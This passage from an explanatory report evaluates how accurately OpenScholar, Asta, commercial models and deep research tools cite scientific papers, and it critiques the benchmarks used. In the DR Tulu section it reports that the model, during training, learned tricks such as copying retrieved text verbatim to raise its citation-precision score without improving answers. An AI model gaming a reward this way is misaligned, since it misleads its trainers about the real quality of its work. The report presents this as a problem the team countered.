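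OpenScholar's preference for highly cited papers should help it find a field's standard works, but puts new papers at a disadvantage because they have had little time to collect citations. The preprint includes no test of OpenScholar without this preference, so it is hard to know whether the preference does more good than harm.

New papers were also harder for OpenScholar to find in the benchmark tests because the collection it used ended 20 months before the team gathered the ScholarQA-Multi questions in September 2024. It depended on live searches for the newest research. The current collection should help, since many of the top 20 papers were from 2023 and 2024 when the team searched it with the ScholarQA-CS questions.

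The cut-off doesn't explain the Casimir answer, though, because all three studies the expert described came out before 2023. OpenScholar may not have had their full text, or it may have ranked them lower because it favors highly cited papers.

A more basic reason is that the reranker scores how well a passage matches the question. It has no information about which paper introduced a method or which one specialists regard as the standard reference. Introductions and review articles often explain a technique in a single clear paragraph, which closely matches a question about that technique, while the original paper may mostly describe apparatus and data. This would explain why OpenScholar-GPT-4o cited a theory paper for a laboratory method, although the study didn't investigate the cause.

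Asai and colleagues acknowledge that OpenScholar "does not consistently retrieve the most representative or relevant papers" for some questions. They suggest it could use publication dates and citation networks (records of which papers cite which). For example, if most papers on nanoparticle cooling cite the same 2011 experiment, a system that followed their references would find that experiment even if the paper describing it matched the question poorly.

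### An independent test of OpenScholar

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether AI systems find the papers that specialists cite. The researchers took 63 computer science papers that appeared on arXiv between April and June 2025, gave each system only the abstract, and had it write the paper's "related work" section, which describes earlier research on the topic. They could then compare the system's references with those the human authors had chosen, 23 per paper on average.

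A language model first sorted the human authors' references into those that were essential and those the authors could have left out or replaced. *Reference coverage* is the share of the essential papers that the system also cited. For *relevance rate*, a language model judged how relevant the system's references were. A third score, here called *key facts*, is the share of the important points in the human-written section that appear in the system's version.

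The table shows the five systems that ran on the same model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout. DeepScholar-ref is the researchers' own system.

| System | Relevance rate | Reference coverage | Key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar | 1.7% | 0.8% | 27.8% |
| DeepResearcher | 38.5% | 4.7% | 23.0% |
| STORM | 21.8% | 0.3% | 18.3% |
| Basic search agent | 44.5% | 6.0% | 19.3% |
| DeepScholar-ref | 43.6% | 10.3% | 24.1% |

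Patel and colleagues' result that almost everything OpenScholar cited was irrelevant is very hard to believe, because OpenScholar also covered more of the key facts than any of the other four systems. They probably got this result because they counted only references that appeared in the text as valid arXiv links. OpenScholar cites numbered passages from its own collection, so many of its references probably didn't count. They also ran it with a different writing model, three times the usual number of passages, and arXiv in place of its normal web search.

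OpenScholar's scores for relevance and coverage in this test are therefore close to meaningless. The other systems' scores are more informative, and even the best of the five found only about a tenth of the essential papers. The task is harder than answering a question, because a system has to work out from an abstract which earlier research matters. Still, the scores suggest that finding the right papers is generally difficult for systems of this kind.

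People also disagree about which papers are the right ones. Patel and colleagues had computer science doctoral students label references as important or unimportant, and compared the majority labels with the language model's. The two agreed 66% of the time, and chance alone would give about 50%. The model's errors were mostly missed papers the students considered important.

Finding the right papers improves an answer's content as well as its reference list. When the researchers gave a stronger version of DeepScholar-ref all the essential papers, instead of having it search for them, the share of key facts its answers included rose from 31% to 53%.

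### Tests of Asta, OpenScholar's successor

ScholarQA, the literature tool that Ai2 built after OpenScholar, became the report-writing feature of Asta, Ai2's current research assistant. Asta searches more than 108 million abstracts and 12 million full papers, and its separate paper-finding feature follows citations from one paper to another, according to UBC Wiki's *Ai2 Asta*. Following citations was one of the improvements the OpenScholar team had suggested. The report-writing feature uses different models and a different search method from OpenScholar, so tests of it are only indirect evidence about OpenScholar.

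In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025) asked this feature ten questions about the study of science, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's impact, and repeated them four days later. Between 34% and 95% of the first report's references reappeared in the second, depending on the question. For a question about whether open-access papers receive more citations, only 13 of the 38 references reappeared.

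Some variation is harmless, because several papers can support the same point equally well. But a field's essential papers should appear every time, and a reader who runs a question only once can't tell which references are essential and which are there by chance. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa didn't assess whether the papers were good choices and left that question to future research.

Asta cites both well-known and obscure papers, even though Semantic Scholar, which it searches, gives priority to highly cited ones. In the first round, 56 of the 262 references had more than 100 citations and 28 had none.

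Open access seems to matter more. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa also analysed Ai2's public record of the roughly 2.1 million papers that Asta has cited for all its users. The five most common sources were arXiv, *PLoS ONE*, *Scientific Reports*, *Sustainability* and *Frontiers in Psychology*, all free to read. They also publish many papers, so they would rank high in any large sample. But specialists in most fields wouldn't consider them the main sources of landmark research, and a tool that can read only free papers in full will tend to cite these sources more than a specialist would.

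Librarians have tested Asta's paper finder more informally. In *Ai2 Paper Finder and Futurehouse PaperQA2*, Tay judges such tools by how many relevant papers they find for a set of sample questions, using the commercial tool Undermind as the standard. Asta's was one of two that seemed worth a closer look, though Tay admits that the tests aren't foolproof. Tay was more critical later, in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, finding that Asta's paper finder and most similar tools followed a fixed sequence of steps and had trouble with requests that didn't fit it.

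## How later commercial models and search tools compare

When the *Nature* article came out in February 2026, the version of GPT-4o that it tested was 21 months old, and GPT-5 had been out for six months. Writing in May 2026, Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, objects in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* that the study compared OpenScholar only with "now-deprecated ancient models". Turner notes that the study left out GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, and "deep research" tools such as Google's Gemini Deep Research, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. In Turner's experience, the newest models invent far fewer references than GPT-4o did, but Turner gives no measurements.

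A newer model might cite papers more accurately because it retains more of them from training, and a search tool might do so because it can look them up. Researchers have mostly tested these two effects separately.

The OpenScholar study included one commercial search product, Perplexity Pro, but Asai and colleagues didn't score its citations because they couldn't collect the text behind them. Later audits of search tools have opened the cited links and used the pages themselves. Asai and colleagues could perhaps have done the same, but many journal articles are behind paywalls, and a whole article is far too long for the small model that judged the citations.

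### Newer models without search

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o and its successors remember papers without web search. The researchers, some of whom had carried out the *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full. They looked up every title the models gave in four databases and checked near matches by hand.

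| Model | Named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it | Share of those with the right authors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |

Turner's impression is right, at least for these models. GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models from Anthropic correctly identified a real paper about three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half the time for GPT-4o. This may be partly because the newer models' training data cover more recent papers.

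The newer models still made up many references. Across the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that doesn't exist, and only 31.8% were right in every detail. A typical error was to give the correct first author and invent the others. Some responses gave a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. One paired the title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

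The test may also have been unusually hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, Topaz and colleagues had identified the missing reference as fabricated, so the models had no correct original to recall. They could still succeed by naming any real paper, because the researchers didn't check whether the paper supported the passage.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, on the grounds that it couldn't supply reliable details. Declining is the right response when a model can't give an accurate reference, and GPT-4o almost never declined. But when Opus 4.8 did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered. Opus 4.8 was therefore cautious but not especially good at identifying which references it could give accurately.

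#### The DeSci Labs run

The closest repeat of the OpenScholar test with newer models comes from DeSci Labs, whose product SciWeave competes with OpenScholar. Koellinger and Ugot drew 100 questions at random from ScholarQABench's biomedicine and neuroscience sets and ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 without search. They left search off because, they say, most researchers use the models that way, but they give no evidence.

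| System | Papers cited per answer | Did not exist | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 3.7 | 59% | 40% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no search | 7.1 | 62% | 31% | 27% |
| SciWeave | 9.9 | 0% | 48% | 42% |

SciWeave, like OpenScholar, cited no nonexistent papers because it can cite only what its search returns. It searches OpenAlex, an index of about 300 million scholarly works.

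The precision scores for the two models without search are suspiciously high. An invented paper can't support anything, so if 59% of GPT-5.2's cited papers didn't exist, its precision should be at most about 41%. It scored 40%, which would require nearly every real paper it cited to support its sentence. SciWeave, which wrote its answers from retrieved papers, scored only 48%. On the neuroscience questions, GPT-5.2's precision was 44%, higher than the share of its cited papers that existed (38%).

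One possible explanation is that the scoring left out invented papers. If so, counting them as failures would lower GPT-5.2's precision to about 16% and Claude Opus 4.6's to about 12%. Another is that the models cited their real papers more often than their invented ones, since precision counts citations and the fabrication rate counts papers. Averaging over answers of different lengths could also distort the scores. Koellinger and Ugot don't explain how they treated invented papers, so the precision and recall scores are hard to trust, but the fabrication rates don't depend on those scores.

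But even the fabrication rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.6 invented 62% of its cited papers in DeSci Labs' test and at most 22.4% of its references in the test by Topaz and colleagues. The second task was probably easier, because the model had to supply one missing reference for a paragraph that already described the finding, rather than choose several papers for a broad question. DeSci Labs also counted a paper as invented if the paper couldn't be matched to a reference index, while Topaz and colleagues used four databases and allowed small differences in titles.

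#### GhostCite's 13 models

*GhostCite* covers models from more companies. It tested 13 models, most released in 2025, by asking them for lists of references in 40 branches of computer science. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The test didn't include GPT-4o, so the results can't show whether newer models have improved on it.

The instructions also made invented references more likely. They required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and did not allow an empty list, so a model that could correctly cite only six suitable papers had to make up the rest or break the instructions. In the artificial intelligence category, xAI's Grok 4 Fast invented all its references, piecing most of them together from the titles of example papers in the prompt.

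No model did well in every field. DeepSeek invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in a catch-all category for other computer science. In digital libraries, GPT-5 invented 93% of its references and Claude Sonnet 4 invented 97%.

The published range combines runs with a search setting on and off. GPT-5 invented 42.5% of its references with the setting off and 59.0% with it on. This increase doesn't show that searching made GPT-5 worse, because the setting also told the models to reason step by step, and the researchers controlled it through an outside service that may not have provided each company's full search tool. For nine of the 13 models, the setting changed the rate of invented references by less than one percentage point, which suggests that those models hardly used search. The results with the setting off are therefore more useful.

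#### The models current in December 2026

No comparable test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on scientific papers seems to exist yet. The nearest evidence is *NitiBench+* (2026), which asked 33 models questions about Thai law and checked whether the sections of legislation they cited from memory exist. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, and one version of Gemini 4 invented one of 3,692. GPT-6.1 Terra, a model related to GPT-6.2 Astra, invented 0.2%.

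These low rates show that models can now cite some kinds of source from memory and almost never invent one. But legislation is much easier to cite than research. A country has a limited number of laws, lawyers refer to them constantly, and their sections are usually numbered in order. If a law has 200 sections, a model that cites section 84 instead of section 48 has still cited a real section, whereas a half-remembered paper title usually doesn't match any real paper. The newest models probably cite scientific papers more accurately than GPT-4o did, but we can't work out by how much from the Thai results.

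### Commercial tools that search first

Models rarely invent references when given a list of real papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested 11 commercial models by giving them 30 papers at a time and asking them to cite about ten. A model's age or size made little difference on this task. GPT-4.1 mini did worst, citing something outside the list 1.1% of the time, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three others never did.

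A commercial search tool has a harder job because it must find suitable pages on the open web and then keep track of their addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* measured how often the addresses were wrong by testing the links in answers from ten search and deep research tools. It classed a link as invented if the link didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page.

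OpenAI's deep research tool invented 3.5% of its links, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's tool invented 13.3%. The average OpenAI report had 41 links, of which one or two were invented, while the average Gemini report had 113, of which about 15 had apparently never existed.

The search version of GPT-4o invented 8.8% of its links. In the OpenScholar study, GPT-4o invented 79–95% of the papers it cited from memory. The two figures measure different things, because a link can be invented even when the paper is real, or can work but lead to the wrong paper. The archive used to check the links is also incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may once have existed.

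None of the dead links from GPT-4o's search version or three other OpenAI models had an archived copy. Real search results normally include some pages that have since gone offline, as the Claude models' links did. The OpenAI models may therefore have written some addresses from memory even though they could search. *NitiBench+* similarly found that several small open models still invented legal references when they had a search tool, because they rarely used it.

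When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 a small program that tests links, the share of its links confirmed as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. However, GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept suggesting links that the program had already rejected.

#### Physics and medicine

Two studies checked references in scientific reviews, which are closer to what OpenScholar produces. One of them, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), compared literature searches by people with searches by the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini. Of the 641 references that only the AI systems found, 3% were invented, but 64% had a wrong detail, such as an author or a year. ChatGPT Deep Research invented none and got every detail right in 78% of its references.

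The AI systems also missed many papers. The people and Gemini together found 508 papers, but Gemini missed 183 of them, more than half of which were recent. The people also missed some papers that Gemini found.

The medical study tested newer models, according to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). Shin, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 heart-disease reviews with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. But only 0.6% of the faulty references were completely made up, which is about 14 at most.

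In 77% of the faulty references, the PubMed number led to a different article. This is a different error from citing real papers for claims they never made, which is how Yesil Science describes it. If the title is right and the number is wrong, a reader can still find the paper, and it may well support the claim. The news report gives no results on whether the papers supported the claims.

Topaz and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which invented about a fifth of its references without search. With search, it invented almost none but still got many details wrong. The tasks were different, but we would expect this change if search gives a model real papers and the model then makes mistakes when writing out their details. Software that copied the whole record from the database would avoid many of these mistakes.

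Shin and colleagues also had a language model check references step by step. Among 270 references that experts had already judged, it caught 60 of the 62 bad ones and wrongly flagged about three good ones. Models did far worse at a similar task in *GhostCite*, but that test relied on the same doubtful search setting.

#### Working links and unsupported claims

A reader who checks only that a citation's link works, or that the page is on the right subject, can miss that the page doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested support for the claim separately from those two checks. They built a research agent, a program in which a language model decides what to search for and then writes a report, and ran it with 14 models.

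| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but the share of claims supported by the cited sources ranged from 39% to 77%. GPT-5.4's links always worked, yet its sources supported fewer than half of its claims. Newer models weren't consistently better: GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5.

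These scores may be too low. The judge was a language model, and for the relevance check it was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. If the support check used the same shortened text, the judge would have failed any claim whose evidence came later, as evidence in a scientific paper usually does. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50–100 of the judge's decisions by hand while adjusting it, but don't report how often its decisions matched human judgments.

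Unlike the OpenScholar team, they counted a citation as covering the uncited sentences before it. This is less strict, but it can mark a citation as wrong for not supporting a sentence that the writer didn't intend it to support.

The test used general research questions, not specifically scientific ones. The paper mentions 130 questions, but the success rates in its table are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so they may come from only 30 questions per model, too few for small differences between models to mean much.

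When Onweller and colleagues let models search or open pages up to 150 times instead of 2, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that the models had too much material to keep track of, which fits the OpenScholar team's finding that a small model's citations got worse when it had more than ten passages.

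Deep research tools may also make citation errors because many of them pass information through several agents before it reaches the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors through three open systems of this kind. In the two systems with stronger models, most errors were wrong citations from the agent coordinating the others. In the system with a smaller model, agents made things up at every stage. A better model may therefore get the facts right but still cite the wrong source for them.

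The next table separates results with and without search. The tests used different questions and counted different kinds of errors, so the systems can't be ranked by their percentages.

| Search? | Test | Model or tool | What the test counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Koellinger and Ugot | GPT-5.2 | Cited paper doesn't exist | 59% |
| No | Koellinger and Ugot | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cited paper doesn't exist | 62% |
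| No | *GhostCite*, search setting off | GPT-5 | Reference doesn't exist | 42.5% |
| No | *GhostCite*, search setting off | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reference doesn't exist | 59.7% |
| No | Topaz and colleagues | Five models from 2026 | Response names a nonexistent paper | 35.3% |
| No | *NitiBench+* | Claude Fable 5.2 | Section of Thai law doesn't exist | 0.02% |
| Yes | *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* | ChatGPT Deep Research | Reference doesn't exist | 0% |
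| Yes | *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* | OpenAI deep research | Link apparently never existed | 3.5% |
| Yes | Yesil Science | GPT-5.5 | Any fault in a reference, usually a wrong identifier | 11.5% |
| Yes | Onweller and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Page doesn't support the claim | 52.3% |

### OpenScholar and deep research tools on the same questions

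Turner calls it an open question whether a specialised system like OpenScholar still has an advantage over newer commercial tools. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) had published a partial answer seven months earlier in *AstaBench*, a set of tests from Ai2. They ran OpenScholar-8B and several commercial tools on ScholarQA-CS2, a successor to the computer science questions in the OpenScholar study. ScholarQA-CS2 has 100 test questions, and language models grade the answers for content as well as citations.

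| System | Score (0–100) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple search agent | 53.3 | $0.10 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 58.0 | $0.004 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 67.3 | $0.42 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.4 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5, simple search agent | 79.8 | $0.37 |
| SciSpace Deep Review | 84.6 | – |
| Elicit | 85.5 | – |
| Asta Scholar QA with Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2 | $0.39 |

OpenScholar-8B scored 9 points below Perplexity's deep research tool and 21 below OpenAI's, but it cost about a hundredth as much as Perplexity's and an even smaller fraction of what OpenAI's cost. The two "simple search agents" used the same search tools, so the 26-point gap between them comes from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5. Turner was right that a newer model could change the comparison, even when both models can search.

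The best results still came from tools made for scientific literature, namely SciSpace, Elicit and Asta Scholar QA. Bragg and colleagues attribute their lead to the citation part of the score, so specialisation still seems to help with citations, although OpenScholar-8B has fallen behind. Asta Scholar QA's result is less convincing than the other two because Ai2 made both the tool and the test, and may have designed them with similar ideas of a good answer. Elicit and SciSpace come from other companies.

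These are overall scores, so we can't tell from them what share of Perplexity's or OpenAI's citations supported their claims. Perplexity's result also comes from a later product than the one in the OpenScholar study, so it doesn't fill the gap in the original comparison.

#### DR Tulu

Asai and several colleagues from the OpenScholar project have since built a deep research model, DR Tulu-8B (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025, *DR Tulu*). It is based on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba about the same size as OpenScholar-8B. OpenScholar follows a fixed sequence of steps, while DR Tulu-8B chooses when to search the web, search for papers, open a page or write.

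The model first learned from 16,000 examples of GPT-5 doing research. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training makes the better attempts more likely. To score an attempt, a language model checks the answer *y* to a question *x* against a list of criteria:

*S*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*ₖ · *J*(*r*ₖ, *y*) / (sum of the positive weights)

Each criterion *r*ₖ has a weight *w*ₖ, and the judge *J* gives 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how well the answer meets it. Faults have negative weights. Suppose an answer fully meets a criterion with weight 2, half meets one with weight 1, and has a fault with weight −1. Its score is (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3, or 0.5.

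During training, another language model compares several of the model's answers to the same question and adds criteria for new strengths and new tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which raises citation precision without improving the answer. The team also rewarded the model separately for citations that support its claims.

The original Qwen3-8B scored 57.2 on ScholarQA-CS2 with DR Tulu's search tools. Training on GPT-5's examples raised the score to 72.3, and reinforcement learning raised it to 88.3. Since the search tools stayed the same, the 31-point gain came from training. Special training added much less to OpenScholar-8B's scores, although the tests and methods were different.

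Shao and colleagues list OpenAI Deep Research at 79.6, GPT-5 with its own search at 74.8 and Gemini 3 Pro with search at 69.8. GPT-5 scored only 61.1 with DR Tulu's search tools, so the way a commercial model searches can change its score by about 14 points. DR Tulu-8B costs about $0.002 per question, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI Deep Research.

DR Tulu-8B's lead over the commercial tools may be due in large part to its attaching a specific passage to each claim. Commercial systems usually give only a link, which makes their claims harder to check. On the team's three other tests, which covered health, research questions and general topics, DR Tulu-8B scored below both OpenAI Deep Research and GPT-5 with its own search.
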